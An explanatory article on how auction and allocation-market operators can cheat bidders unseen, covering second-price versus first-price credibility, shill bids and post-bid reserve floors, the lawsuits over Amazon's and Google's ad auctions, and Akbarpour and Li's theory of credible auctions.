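# Cheating by the operators of auctions and allocation markets, and the tools that verify their conduct

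## What can an auction operator do that bidders cannot see?

An auction sells something by collecting bids and applying a rule that determines the winner and the price. The operator is the person, firm or program that collects the bids and announces the result, such as the auctioneer in a saleroom or the platform in an online sale. The operator usually sees every bid, while each bidder sees only their own, and the operator often earns more when the price is higher. Operator cheating means using that position to break the announced rules, for instance by inventing a rival's bid or ignoring a real one.

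Markets without prices also have operators. A school authority collects families' ranked lists of schools and assigns places, and an organ-allocation body matches donated kidneys to patients on a waiting list. Applicants in these markets depend on an operator that holds everyone's reports but tells each applicant only their own result.

Economists long set this problem aside. Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, point out that the standard approach assumes operators will follow the rules even when breaking them would benefit them. The same approach assumes bidders will misstate their preferences whenever that helps them.

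### Three formats and one example

Suppose three people want the same painting, and the most that each would pay is 100, 70 and 40. Economists say that such bidders have private values: each knows what the painting is worth to him and would not change his mind on hearing what it is worth to the others. (Bidders for an oil field are in a different position, since a rival's estimate tells them something about how much oil there is.)

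In a second-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose three people bid for a painting that is worth 100 to the first bidder, and the higher of the other two values is 70. If all three bid what the painting is worth to them, the first bidder wins and pays 70. The economist William Vickrey explained why no bidder can do better by bidding something else in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961). A bidder's own bid determines whether he wins, but not what he pays. If the first bidder bid 80, he would still pay 70; if he bid 60, he would lose a painting that he could have had at a profit of 30. Bidding 120 would change the outcome only if a rival had bid between 100 and 120, and then he would win at a loss. Auction rules are strategy-proof when bidding one's true value is best whatever the others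 do. Vickrey also saw a practical benefit in bidders needing to work out only what the article is worth to them, without researching what others might offer.

In a first-price auction the bids are also sealed, but the winner pays his own bid. Bidding the full 100 would leave the first bidder no profit, so he bids less, by an amount that depends on what he expects the others to bid. If all three bidders are risk-neutral and know that values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, in equilibrium each bids two-thirds of his value, and the first bidder offers about 67. Vickrey showed that the two formats produce the same average price when bidders all have the same information about one another. An honest seller whose bidders trust him therefore has little reason to avoid the second-price rule.

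In an ascending auction, the price rises until one bidder remains. The bidder who values the painting at 40 drops out first, then the one who values it at 70, and the painting sells for about 70. A bidder's best plan is again to stay in until the price reaches their own value, whatever the others do. The result matches the second-price auction, except that neither the operator nor the other bidders learn that the winner would have paid up to 100.

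Any of these formats can have a reserve price, the lowest price at which the seller will sell. In an honest auction, the reserve is fixed before anyone sees the bids. A reserve of 80 would raise the winner's payment in the second-price auction from 70 to 80, and a reserve of 110 would leave the painting unsold.

### What each participant observes

A bidder in a sealed-bid sale knows what he bid, whether he won and, if he won, what he paid. Akbarpour and Li's model assumes he sees nothing else. The operator in their model telephones each bidder separately and can tell each one anything she likes about the others. They present this as a benchmark, since many real auctions make some information public, but bidders at the large auction houses often cannot see who else is bidding. Many signal with a wink or a lifted pencil that the others do not notice, and many more bid by telephone or online.

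Now let the operator of the second-price auction open envelopes containing 100, 70 and 40. The honest price is 70. She charges 99. The winner knows that he bid 100, that he won and that he owes 99, and he would have known exactly the same things if somebody else had really bid 99. In Akbarpour and Li's phrase, his observation has an "innocent explanation". The two losers have nothing to go on either, since they would have lost in any case. The operator has gained 29 for the seller, and neither the winner nor a loser can show on his own that anything is wrong. (Akbarpour and Li call an auction credible when the operator gains nothing from any undetectable breach of this kind.)

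The same trick fails in a first-price auction. A winner who bid 100 owes exactly 100, even if 71 would have been enough to win, so charging him more would be an obvious breach of the rules. But the operator can still cheat in choosing the winner. If the operator gives the painting to a friend who bid 70, the bidder who offered 100 learns only that he lost, and he may assume that somebody bid 101.

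Publishing the price may not expose a fake bid. Auctioneers of art and wine typically reveal the price at which a lot sold but keep the winner's name secret. Suppose the operator announces a price of 99. The bidders who offered 70 and 40 each see a price above their own bid and conclude that someone else bid 99. The three bidders would discover that no such bid existed only if they told each other what they had bid.

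Participants can check even less when no money is involved. A family that ranked a popular school first and did not get it is told that applicants with higher priority filled the places, and would be told the same if an official had moved a colleague's child up the list. The National Resident Matching Program, which assigns new American doctors to hospitals, publishes aggregate statistics but nothing that identifies individual doctors or hospitals, and Akbarpour and Li add that its rules limit what participants may tell one another. Privacy is an obvious reason for such secrecy. Publishing each school's cutoff, the priority score of the last applicant it admitted, is a partial remedy, because a rejected applicant with a higher score would know that something went wrong. Dianat and Freer (2023), in *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions*, credit this proposal to Hakimov and Raghavan, who found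 support for it in a laboratory experiment.

### The operator's moves

An operator who wants to cheat has more options than inflating one number. With the same three bids, and second-price rules unless the line says otherwise, the main ones look like this:

- Misreporting a rival bid: the operator tells the winner that the next-best offer was 99 and charges him 99.
- Placing a shill bid, that is, a bid by or for the seller or operator under the guise of a real bidder: an accomplice submits 99, so that the file now contains a document to support the price.
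- Setting the reserve after seeing the bids: the operator opens the envelopes, announces that the reserve was 95 all along and charges 95.
- Discarding a bid: the envelope with 100 in it goes missing, and the bidder who offered 70 wins at 40.
- Leaking bids: in a first-price auction, the operator tells a favoured bidder who was about to offer 100 that the best rival offer is 70, and he offers 71.
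- Misstating supply: the operator has two identical prints and announces one, sells it for 70, then "finds" the second and sells that for 40. Announcing both and charging each winner the highest losing bid would have brought 40 apiece.
- Choosing the rules with inside knowledge: the operator knows from earlier sales that one customer will go to 100 and nobody else beyond 70, so she publishes a reserve of 95 before the bidding opens.

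The last of these may break no rule. The operator publishes the reserve before the bids, as it should, and the objection is to where it got the number. Similarly, a school authority could pick whichever tie-breaking rule favours a particular applicant.

The seller can also be the victim. When a bid disappears or leaks, the seller loses money, and an operator who is only the seller's agent may accept that loss in return for a bribe. Vickrey described an elaborate scheme in which the top bidder and the seller's agent show the top bid to the second-highest bidder, pay him to keep quiet, and set the price at the third-highest bid. In the example, the painting then sells for 40 instead of 70, which leaves 30 for the conspirators to divide. Vickrey thought such corruption would be a serious disadvantage of the second-price method if nobody could prevent it.

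An operator can cheat even when there is only one buyer. Akbarpour and Li describe a middleman who passes a seller's price to a buyer for a 10 per cent commission. The middleman can quote the buyer a higher price and keep the difference, because neither side hears what she tells the other.

Akbarpour and Li note that the law permits Christie's and Sotheby's to call out fictitious bids, known as chandelier bids, to give an impression of demand. An auctioneer who does this in an ascending auction risks losing the sale, because she doesn't know how high the last bidder will go. She is better placed when an absent bidder has left his maximum with her. *When does cheating on mail-in bids pay?* analyses an ascending auction with one such bid and no reserve price. In that setting, fictitious bids raise the auctioneer's revenue when the absent bidder's value is more likely to be the highest in the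 sale than the second-highest, even if bidders expect the practice.

It also matters who places the false bid. A private seller who lists a painting on someone else's platform and bids on it through a friend's account is cheating, but he is not the operator and cannot see the hidden maximum of 100. He has to guess, and if he bids 105 he ends up buying his own painting. The platform can see the 100 and stop at 99, but most of the extra money goes to the seller. *Vickrey Auctions in Practice* (Lucking-Reiley, 2000), a study of stamp and online auctions, put the commission at 5 per cent or less for internet auction sites and around 25 per cent for traditional auctioneers. Out of an overcharge of 29, an internet platform would therefore collect at most about 1.50 and a traditional house about 7. An auctioneer who owns the goods keeps all 29. Bidders are worst off when the party that sees the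 bids also owns the goods or passes what it sees to the owner.

Bidders cheat too, by agreeing among themselves to bid low or by bidding under several names. *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical* (Rothkopf, 2007), a critique of the many-item extension of the second-price auction, lists those practices separately from false bids by the operator. The distinction matters because a remedy for one kind of cheating can be useless against another. For example, an identity check that stops a bidder from opening a second account does not stop an operator from entering a false bid.

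### Stamps, Vickrey and the fear of cheating

Lucking-Reiley found that stamp dealers had been running second-price auctions since at least 1893, although economists generally credited Vickrey with inventing them in 1961. In 1893, Wainwright & Lewis of Northampton, Massachusetts, offered to sell each lot by mail for a few cents more than the second-highest bid. The New York dealer William P. Brown explained the rule to his customers in 1897 with an example. Brown offers $1.50 for a lot himself and receives mail bids of $1.60, $2 and $10. The $10 bidder gets the lot for $2.10, but has to trust Brown not to charge any of the other $7.90. By the time Vickrey published, at least several hundred stamp firms had run mail sales on these terms.

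Vickrey wrote that the second-price method might not be "automatically self-policing" to quite the same extent as the first-price method, but he expected "no real difficulty". He proposed showing the winner the second-best bid and having a trustworthy holder receive and certify all bids before the seller saw any of them, so that nobody could add a late shill bid just under the top one. For a sale run by an agent on behalf of a government or large company, he also advised publishing the final terms, which would alert a bidder whose offer the agent had improperly overlooked. These precautions are sensible, but they require bidders to trust the holder instead of the seller, and they don't stop an accomplice from submitting a shill bid before the deadline.

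Outside the stamp trade, the format remained rare. *Why Are Vickrey Auctions Rare?* (Rothkopf, Teisberg and Kahn, 1990) offered two explanations. Bidders fear that the operator will cheat, and they are reluctant to reveal their true values because people they later do business with may learn them. For example, a company known to have been willing to pay 100 for a site is in a weak position when it negotiates with its builders. The paper gave more weight to this reluctance than to the fear of cheating, and formally modelled only the reluctance.

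*Two Models of Bid-Taker Cheating in Vickrey Auctions* (Rothkopf and Harstad, 1995) models the effects of bidders' fear of cheating. In the first model, which covers a single auction, an honest operator does not choose a second-price auction. The painting example suggests why. If all three bidders expect to pay their full bids, they will shade them as they would in a first-price auction, to roughly 67, 47 and 27. A cheat then charges 67, while an honest operator collects 47 and gains nothing from being honest. In the second model, auctions are repeated and the operator has a reputation to lose. A trusted operator who cheats whenever it is profitable eventually destroys the trust he profited from.

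Herbert Trenchard, a collector who had taken part in stamp sales for many years, told Lucking-Reiley in an interview that he sent mail bids only to firms he trusted and kept those bids conservative. He also worried that a dealer who received a very high bid would see that the lot might be worth more than he had thought, and could withdraw it. Some absent bidders kept their maximum from the auctioneer by hiring an agent, at a commission of 1 to 5 per cent, to attend an ascending auction for them.

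The best-documented case of actual cheating comes from a confession by Jeff Purser, who ran public auctions and mail sales of stamps in Connecticut in the 1980s. His terms promised to reduce every mail bid to one step above the next-highest bid, and at first he did so. Then, in a sale held just before a bank loan fell due, he invoiced an elderly and trusting customer for his full bid on every lot, including lots where the second bid was far lower. His wife Melissa, who ran the business with him, noticed the next day. She said she would go along only if the next catalogue stated that lots sold at one step above the second bid "unless we need the money". Purser recalculated the invoices for the whole sale and later left the trade. Melissa could detect the overcharging because she had access to the other bids, but the customer could not have discovered it from his invoice. The account is one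 man's recollection. Purser also said he had seen other auctioneers do things with mail bids that he had sworn never to do, but nobody knows how common the practice was.

A laboratory experiment gives a rough idea of how often sellers overcharge when they can. Dianat and Freer put participants into groups of one seller and two buyers for ten rounds. In one treatment, 48 sellers saw both bids and knew that the rules called for charging the lower one, but could charge anything up to the winner's own bid. The groups were anonymous and changed every round, so nobody could build a reputation. Three sellers never overcharged, 22 sometimes did and 23 did at every opportunity, but only six charged the winner's full bid every time. On average, the sellers took 60 per cent of the gap between the two bids, which for the painting would mean a price of 88. They were more likely to cheat when the gap was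 wide.

The buyers seem to have anticipated much of this. They bid about 83 per cent of their values, compared with 101 per cent when the seller had no say in the price and 74 per cent in a first-price auction. To find out what was restraining the sellers, Dianat and Freer ran the same game without stating any pricing rule. Sellers then took 27 percentage points more of the gap, so a stated rule restrains sellers somewhat even when nobody can enforce it. The stakes were small, however (an overcharge of 29 tokens was worth £1.45), and it is unclear how far a company that processes bids in bulk would show the same restraint as a person looking at two.

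That question became more pressing as second-price auctions moved online. Lucking-Reiley described how eBay took a hidden maximum from each bidder and raised the bidder's offer only as far as necessary; he entered $800 for some used software and paid $550. At the time, eBay published the losing bids with the bidders' e-mail addresses. This reassured him somewhat, because a suspicious winner could check with the losers, unless the site had many confederates posing as them. Varian and Harris (2014) reported in *The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice* that exchanges for display ads, which auction space on web pages, generally used the second-price format too. Their customers had no comparable list of losers. An industry newsletter quoted by Akbarpour and Li reported in 2017 that some online auctioneers were raising their price floors after the bids came in, and that publishers and advertisers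 could not be sure which of them the auctioneer was cheating unless they compared their data.

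## What have Google and Amazon been found or alleged to have done in their ad auctions?

The American government now accuses Amazon of raising the price of an ad after the bids are in, much as the 2017 newsletter described. A federal court has already ruled that Google used its control of ad auctions to build illegal monopolies. The findings against Google came from trials, but no court has yet tested the case against Amazon.

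### An auction in under a second

When someone opens a news site, the page has an empty space for an ad. The site's owner (the publisher) uses a program called an ad server to offer the space to one or more exchanges, which are automated auction houses. The exchanges request bids from buying tools, the programs advertisers use to buy ad space. Each advertiser has already specified in its tool whom it wants to reach and how much it will pay. The exchange picks a winner, and the ad server loads the winning ad.

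Selling search ads takes fewer steps because a search engine or online shop sells space on its own pages. Gizmodo, quoting Bloomberg, reports that Google's search auctions finish less than a second after a user enters a query. Google says its ad system handles 55 million requests a second, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Google must rework digital advertising system, Virginia judge rules*.

At that speed nobody looks at individual bids. Advertisers later get a report of their clicks and what those clicks cost, and publishers get a statement of their earnings. According to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*, advertisers can see what they paid but can't necessarily establish how the seller arrived at the price. A stamp collector who suspected his dealer could at least try to find the other bidders, but an advertiser would have to find out who else bid for a single click by an unknown shopper.

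### A floor that arrives after the bids

Suppose two advertisers bid $2.00 and $0.80 for a click in a second-price auction. The winner should pay $0.80 (in practice a cent more), but an operator who sets the reserve price, or floor, after seeing the bids can put it at $1.80 and collect an extra dollar.

A floor of $1.80 published in advance would have led to the same price here, but the timing matters when the top bid is below the floor. If the top two bids are instead $1.50 and $0.80, a published floor of $1.80 leaves the space unsold and the operator earns nothing. That risk discourages operators from publishing high floors. An operator who applies the floor after seeing the bids can waive it and charge the top bidder his full $1.50.

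| Pricing rule | Bids of $2.00 and $0.80 | Bids of $1.50 and $0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| No floor | Winner pays $0.80 | Winner pays $0.80 |
| Floor of $1.80, announced and binding | Winner pays $1.80 | No sale |
| Floor of $1.80, applied afterwards and waived for lower bids | Winner pays $1.80 | Winner pays $1.50 |

A bidder who knew about the last rule wouldn't bid his true value. In the first auction he could bid $0.81, win, and pay $0.81, since the operator waives the floor for low bids. He doesn't know the rival's bid, so he would have to lower his own gradually over many auctions, shading his bids as he would under first-price rules. An operator therefore earns most from this kind of floor while bidders still believe they are in a second-price auction.

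### The case against Amazon

On 31 August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection and competition agency, and 22 states sued Amazon in federal court in Seattle, accusing it of deceiving advertisers about how it sets prices. The suit is civil, unlike the criminal cases some shill bidders have faced.

Amazon sells ad space among its search results, mainly to merchants who trade on its site. Advertising brought it almost $69 billion in 2025, according to NPR's *The U.S. sues Amazon again* (2026). Amazon's training materials gave an example in which three sellers bid $0.75, $0.60 and $0.45, and the highest bidder wins and pays about $0.61, just above the second-highest bid. The FTC and 22 states allege that Amazon abandoned this rule in 2018 for one type of ad, in 2019 for its main type, Sponsored Products, and by 2023 for display ads. They put the overcharge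 at more than $20 billion, spread over some 1.2 million American advertisers, according to Morton's *FTC, 22 States Say Amazon Secretly Charged $20B+ In Ad Auction Surcharges* (2026).

The trade publication PPC Land (2026) describes the alleged procedure. Amazon first runs a second-price auction that ranks ads by bid and by relevance to the search, which sets the price the winner would owe. It then calculates a "soft reserve", its own figure for what the ad space is worth. If the soft reserve is higher than the auction price, Amazon charges the soft reserve instead, up to the winner's full bid. One Amazon scientist called the soft reserve "an invented auction participant", and the FTC considers it essentially a shill bid.

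The method matches the last row of the table. Amazon's estimate doesn't have to depend on the bids. Amazon could work out a figure of $1.80 before the auction, because the operator uses its knowledge of the bids when it decides to take $1.50 from a bidder who falls short.

Amazon's internal reports apparently tracked how often an advertiser paid exactly its own bid. For Sponsored Products, the figure was 4 per cent during five weeks in autumn 2020, between 30 and 40 per cent in 2021, 70 per cent in 2022, between 52 and 64 per cent in weekly reports from autumn 2023, and about 80 per cent in 2024. By 2024, according to an internal plan, prices had little room left to grow "unless we can nudge advertisers to increase their bids".

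The public version of the complaint originally left out most of the financial figures. Search Engine Journal's *FTC Unseals Details In Amazon Ads Auction Surcharge Suit* covers the passages that the FTC made public on 5 November 2026. The plaintiffs allege that Amazon raised prices above the auction result by up to 50 per cent on ordinary days and up to 250 per cent during big shopping events. Higher surcharges in the 2022 holiday season were meant to bring in an extra $87 million worldwide. In 2023 the head of Amazon Ads, worried about missing the company's financial plan, wrote in an email that he hoped for at least $40 million from reserves. The email is hard to reconcile with the idea that a soft reserve measures what a space is worth, because that value shouldn't depend on how far Amazon is behind its plan.

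### Why advertisers didn't find out

Amazon's invoices didn't list individual clicks, and its reports combined many auctions into averages, so advertisers couldn't compare the price of a click with their bid for it. Many advertisers also let Amazon's software adjust their bids, by as much as 900 per cent for some placements, so they didn't know what they had bid. PPC Land quotes an internal document from 2020 that makes this point about automatic bidding. Staff also wrote that busy shopping seasons made price rises harder to notice.

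Some advertisers noticed in December 2021, when Amazon's auction team in effect removed its limit on the surcharge for a single click on the 10th and prices jumped. From the 13th, more than twenty agencies and advertisers complained. Agencies with thousands of clients saw costs rise across their clients within a day, though nobody had changed a bid, and reported that pricing looked close to first-price. Amazon prepared a reply for its account managers, attributing the increase to shopping patterns around Black Friday and Cyber Monday. The agencies had a good idea of what was happening because they could pool many customers' bills, but they could not prove it.

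Asking Amazon directly didn't help either. In February 2024 the chief executive of one advertiser asked the head of Amazon Ads whether he would pay $5 if he bid $5 against competitors bidding $1.50 to $2.00. The answer described a second-price auction, in which a $2.00 bid against a $1.00 bid costs $1.01. The chief executive wrote back that he had therefore set a $5 bid on every keyword.

The evidence for the allegations came from Amazon's own files. The company learned of the FTC's investigation in September or October 2024 (the complaint gives both dates) and eventually handed over about 1.5 million pages. In September 2024, Amazon researchers published a paper on how advertisers react to changes in auction pricing, and the manager in charge of Sponsored Products pricing had it taken down. Amazon first mentioned reserve prices on its website in October 2025, on a single support page. In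 March 2026 it added that the price might exceed the runner-up's bid. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Faces Billions in Penalties From Potential FTC Ad Suit* (2026) reported in June that the FTC had drafted a complaint.

### Amazon's answer

Amazon accepts that it uses soft reserves but denies that it deceived or harmed anyone. It argues that as its system gave more weight to relevance, well-matched ads with low bids began to win and good ad spaces sold for less than they were worth, which soft reserves corrected. Amazon adds that reserves are common in the industry and that no advertiser ever paid more than its bid. Since 2018, its campaign setup tool has described the bid as the most an advertiser could be charged.

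That description is accurate, but it applies equally to first-price and second-price auctions. Amazon says the one-cent explanations were left over in training materials that were little used, and that three of the courses had 1,849 enrolments in total. The plaintiffs also cite sales presentations to Sony and Samsung, which Amazon's lawyers had approved, and the 2024 email from the head of the business. If the plaintiffs quote these fairly, Amazon's explanation accounts for only part of the evidence.

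Amazon and the plaintiffs measure harm against different baselines. Amazon estimates that advertisers saved over $8 billion between 2021 and 2025 compared with an auction that ranked ads by bid alone. The plaintiffs compare the price charged with the second price that Amazon had already calculated for the same click. PPC Land observes that both calculations could be correct, but that only the plaintiffs' calculation bears on the alleged deception, because it uses the price Amazon had told advertisers to expect.

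Amazon's better argument is that advertisers set bids according to what they pay and sell, not according to a description of the auction. If so, a false description would do little damage. Amazon reports that the average winning bid for Sponsored Products search ads fell by half from 2019 to 2024, while the cost per click stayed flat after inflation. It credits relevance for the fall in bids, but the same pattern would appear if advertisers had noticed that they were paying their full bids and lowered them. But the two figures also imply that the share of the winning bid Amazon collected roughly doubled, as the plaintiffs allege.

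The internal documents suggest that many advertisers didn't adjust. Morton quotes a 2023 document that reported bids of $100 or $1,000 from advertisers who trusted Amazon not to run a first-price auction. Amazon also tested a higher surcharge limit that year, saw no significant change in bids or budgets, and made the limit permanent. Perhaps sophisticated advertisers adapted and small ones didn't, in which case the average doesn't show who bore the cost. The plaintiffs chose the quotations, though, and Amazon will be able to put them in context at trial.

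### Google's search ads

Google also sells the space above its search results under a version of the second-price rule. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of the federal court in Washington, D.C., ruled that Google was an illegal monopolist in search. His opinion described several ways Google had raised ad prices without inventing a bid.

Google ranks search ads by the bid multiplied by a quality score, which depends heavily on how likely the user is to click. The winner pays the smallest amount that would have kept it in first place. Suppose the first advertiser bids $2.00 and has a 10 per cent chance of a click, while the second bids $0.80 and has a 5 per cent chance. The first pays $0.40, which is just enough to match the second. Google also applies an adjustment called squashing, which moves the runner-up's score closer to the winner's. If Google treats the second advertiser's chance as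 8 per cent, the winner's price rises to $0.64, although both bids are unchanged. Mehta also described a rule under which Google sometimes swapped the top two advertisers at random when they were close, which gave the leader a reason to bid more.

This is harder to call cheating in the strict sense, because Google had never published the whole formula, so advertisers had no exact rule to hold it to. But it raises the winner's bill just as a higher rival bid would, and the winner can't tell the difference. The details emerged from internal documents and Google employees' testimony at trial.

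The court found that Google had raised text-ad prices in small steps so that advertisers would mistake the increases for ordinary fluctuations. PPC Land reports that in September 2025 the court ordered Google to publicly disclose material changes to its ad auctions. According to Badini, a lawyer who has written on the search remedies, the final judgment is dated 5 December 2025 and lasts six years. Advertisers still won't see the scores that Google used to price a particular click.

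### Google on both sides of the exchange

For display ads on other companies' websites, Google ran the ad server that most publishers used (DoubleClick for Publishers, or DFP), a leading exchange (AdX) and two buying tools. Of the buying tools, AdWords (now Google Ads) serves mostly smaller advertisers and DV360 serves large ones. Google therefore handled publishers' floor prices, rival exchanges' offers and many of the advertisers' bids.

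On 17 April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema of the federal court in eastern Virginia ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for publisher ad servers and ad exchanges. The Justice Department and 17 states had brought the case in 2023. Because it was an antitrust case, the main issue was whether Google's conduct shut out competitors, not whether Google had lied to its customers. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) lists First Look, Last Look and Unified Pricing Rules among the policies that the court found Google had used to disadvantage competitors and manipulate auctions in its favour.

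First Look let AdX buy an ad space before any other exchange could bid. The ad server used an estimate of what other exchanges usually paid, say $1.00, and an AdX buyer who bid more than that got the space. Another exchange might have had a customer willing to pay $1.60 to reach that particular reader, but it couldn't bid. According to PPC Land's report on the remedies (2026), Index Exchange, a competitor that sued Google in November 2025, dates the practice to 2010.

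Publishers responded by collecting bids from other exchanges first and giving the best one to Google's ad server as the price to beat. This created Last Look, which let AdX bid with access to the best outside bid. If that bid was $1.60, AdX could win with $1.61. In a sealed contest, it would have had to bid without that information and might have paid the publisher $1.80. Last Look is the leaked bid from the painting example, with the operator's own exchange as the favoured bidder. People in the trade knew about both practices well before the trial, and Google's *A look at our remedies proposal in the DOJ ad tech case* (2025) describes them as phased out long ago.

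Under dynamic revenue share, Google lowered its commission on individual sales so that an AdX buyer could win. The commission was normally about 20 per cent of the sale. Suppose an AdX buyer bids $1.90 and the best outside offer is $1.60. After a 20 per cent commission the publisher would receive $1.52 from AdX, so the outside bidder would win. If Google cut its commission to 15 per cent, the publisher would receive just over $1.61 and the AdX buyer would win. Only a company that knew the outside offer could tell when a cut would change the result. A group of states led by Texas, which sued Google in 2020, alleges that Google later recovered the money by taking more than its usual share on other sales. The European Commission documented the practice in its ad tech decision of September 2025, which fined Google €2.95 billion. Google has asked the EU courts to annul that decision. Montoya's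 list of the Virginia court's findings, which isn't exhaustive, doesn't mention dynamic revenue share by name.

Google publicly announced its Unified Pricing Rules in 2019, when it moved its exchange, AdX, to a first-price auction. Until then, a publisher could set a higher price floor for AdX than for other exchanges, for instance to offset AdX's advantages. The new rules required the same floor for every exchange. Google presented the change as a simplification, but the Virginia court counted it among the practices that strengthened Google's monopoly. Google used its control of the rules to remove a defence that publishers had against AdX, without misleading any bidder about a price.

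Google's Bernanke programme is the closest to outright misreporting, but it remains an allegation. The Texas suit describes it roughly as follows. Two advertisers bid $2.00 and $1.50 for a space through Google's buying tool, and the best bid from anyone else is $0.80. In a second-price auction, the publisher should get $1.50 before commission. Google withholds the $1.50 bid from the auction, so the publisher gets $0.80, but Google still charges the winning advertiser $1.50 and puts the remaining $0.70 in a pool.

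Google then spends the pool on auctions that its advertisers would otherwise lose. If one of them bids $1.00 and an outside buyer bids $1.20, Google raises its advertiser's bid above $1.20, charges the advertiser $1.00 and covers the other $0.20 from the pool. The second publisher gets $1.20 instead of the $1.00 it would have received. The first publisher loses revenue, and the outside buyer loses an auction it would have won. Neither can see this from its own records, and the advertisers get what they expected at a price they had agreed to.

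Details of Bernanke became public in 2021, when Google filed an improperly redacted response in the Texas case. Google denies wrongdoing. The Atlantic, a magazine that sells ad space through Google, sued over Bernanke and other programmes in January 2026. Koenig (2025), in *Google Liable Again As DOJ's Ad Tech Win Extends To MDL*, reports that a New York judge has applied the Virginia liability finding to the lawsuits by publishers and advertisers in his court, so they don't have to prove it again. That finding of monopoly doesn't by itself establish what Bernanke did to any plaintiff.

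### What Google must now disclose

The Justice Department wanted Google to sell AdX and to publish the code its ad server uses to choose the final winner. It also wanted the option to force a sale of the rest of the ad server later. Brinkema rejected all three on 2 September 2026. PPC Land reports her practical reasons: there was no obvious buyer, the market could change before a sale was complete, appeals could take years, and small publishers who use the ad server for free might suffer.

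She chose rules of conduct instead. Google may not use First Look or Last Look for open-web display ads, and publishers will again be able to set different floors for different bidders. AdX must send live bids to competing ad servers and to Prebid, open-source software that many publishers use to run their own auctions. The Department of Justice (2026) adds that AdWords may no longer discriminate in its bidding in ways that harm advertisers and publishers, and that Google has agreed to disclose how its auctions work.

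Google had offered this disclosure as an alternative to publishing its code. In its post-trial brief, Google proposed giving publishers data on the ad server's "final logic", and in its public summary it promised them more information about why a particular ad won. A publisher with the winning and losing bids for a space could check whether the ad server had picked the highest bid. The publisher would have caught Last Look quickly, for example, from a long run of AdX wins by a single cent.

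The rules will last six years. Accounts differ on whether the plaintiffs had wanted ten or fifteen. A monitor and a technical committee will oversee compliance, but Digiday's *Google's ad tech remedies decoded* notes that the monitor reports only every three months and that Google gets more than a month to fix a problem before anyone can take the problem to the judge. Some of the technical changes are due within 15 months. According to iClarified (2026), Brinkema gave the two sides 30 days from her September order to submit a joint proposal for the final judgment. The Justice Department was still considering its options after the full opinion came out.

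Critics doubt publishers will be able to verify much. Alan Chapell, a privacy consultant quoted by Digiday, expects Google to attach conditions to access and to rely on opaque privacy technology that keeps publishers from auditing what happens to their data. He also expects Google to obey narrow bans on old practices while it develops new ones. Montoya points out that the judge rejected almost all the proposed protections against retaliation, which could matter to a publisher that wants to complain about its main source of income. The order also covers only open-web display ads, which by Google's figures accounted for 11 per cent of AdWords ad impressions in 2025, down from more than 40 per cent in 2019.

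The order doesn't cover DV360 either, because the government hadn't shown in court that it played a part in the illegal conduct. Index Exchange alleges that from 2017 a programme called Poirot used DV360 to cut bids on competing exchanges by as much as 90 per cent while sending full bids to AdX. The European Commission's decision also covers Poirot. Bid data from an exchange wouldn't reveal these cuts. If an advertiser was willing to pay $2.00 and its buying tool sent $0.20, the data would accurately record a $0.20 bid. Nor would the data reveal a bid that the tool never sent, as in the Bernanke allegations. To detect a reduced or missing bid, the publisher would need to know what the advertiser had told the tool to pay.

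## Which auction formats leave the operator no gain from misreporting bids?

The case against Amazon relies on internal files that no advertiser could have seen. A seller who wants bidders to trust her without an investigation can choose rules under which she gains nothing by lying about the bids. Akbarpour and Li showed that, under several assumptions, the first-price and ascending auctions have this property but the second-price auction doesn't. Later work suggests that the ascending auction is more robust to changes in those assumptions than the first-price auction.

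### Calls, records and innocent explanations

In Akbarpour and Li's model, the operator promises to run a particular auction, and every bidder knows its rules. She then telephones the bidders privately, one at a time. In each call she says something that the promised auction allows ("the price is now 60, do you stay in?") and hears the reply. She can call the same bidder more than once, and at any point she can stop, name a winner and state what each bidder owes. The rules prescribe her calls, but a dishonest operator can change their order, report bids that nobody made or stop early.

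Each bidder has a record of the messages he heard, his replies, whether he won and what he paid. The record has an innocent explanation if the other bidders could have had values that would have produced the same record under an honest operator. A safe deviation is a breach of the rules that leaves every bidder with an innocent explanation, whatever the bidders' true values are. These explanations don't have to be consistent with each other. For example, an operator who keeps the painting can tell each of the three bidders that another bidder outbid him, and each can believe it even though it can't be true of all three.

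An auction is credible if following the rules earns the operator at least as much, on average, as any safe deviation would. It can therefore be credible even if cheating is easy. In a first-price auction for a painting with bids of 100 and 70, the operator can safely give the painting to a friend who bid 70, but she would lose 30 in revenue. The model assumes that she wants revenue and so would not do this. An operator who cares more about who wins needs a separate analysis.

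The model also accepts any innocent explanation that is possible, however unlikely. If a winner pays 99 per cent of his bid in every auction for a year, each payment still has an innocent explanation. Akbarpour and Li accept that frequent bidders, such as online advertisers, might detect the pattern statistically, roughly as the agencies did when Amazon's prices jumped in December 2021. Someone who buys a spectrum licence once a decade takes part in too few auctions to do this.

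Some deviations work only if the operator starts breaking the rules early. In Akbarpour and Li's three-participant example, the operator gets the outcome she wants by calling the third participant before the second. If she had called the second first, as the rules required, he would have known that this outcome was impossible. In an auction with several rounds, then, checking that the announced result fits the bids does not rule out cheating, because the operator may have changed what she told participants along the way.

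### Two properties out of three

A seller might want an auction that is strategy-proof, credible, and sealed-bid. Sealed-bid auctions are quick because each bidder acts only once. Akbarpour and Li's trilemma is that no optimal auction has all three properties.

The result covers auctions of a single item in which bidders have private values and only the winner pays. The values must be independent, so that learning one bidder's value reveals nothing about another's, and they must all come from the same distribution. That distribution must also be regular, a technical condition explained below. An optimal auction brings the seller the highest possible average revenue when bidders are free to stay out, which requires the right reserve price.

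| Format, with the best reserve | Sealed bids | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dutch (descending) | No | No | Yes |

The conflict comes from how the auction sets the winner's payment. If the same sealed bid can win at two different prices, the operator can always charge the higher one, as she did when she charged 99 for the painting instead of 70. A sealed-bid auction is therefore credible only if each bid fixes the price the bidder pays if he wins. But then bidders shade their bids, as they do under first-price rules, so the auction isn't strategy-proof.

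The first-price auction is credible because any safe deviation that sells the painting charges the buyer exactly his own bid, and an honest operator already collects the highest bid. Under the assumptions above, it is the only optimal sealed-bid auction that is credible. An auction isn't credible just because winners pay their own bids, however. If the rules gave the painting to the second-highest bidder at his own bid, the operator would gain by selling it to the highest bidder instead.

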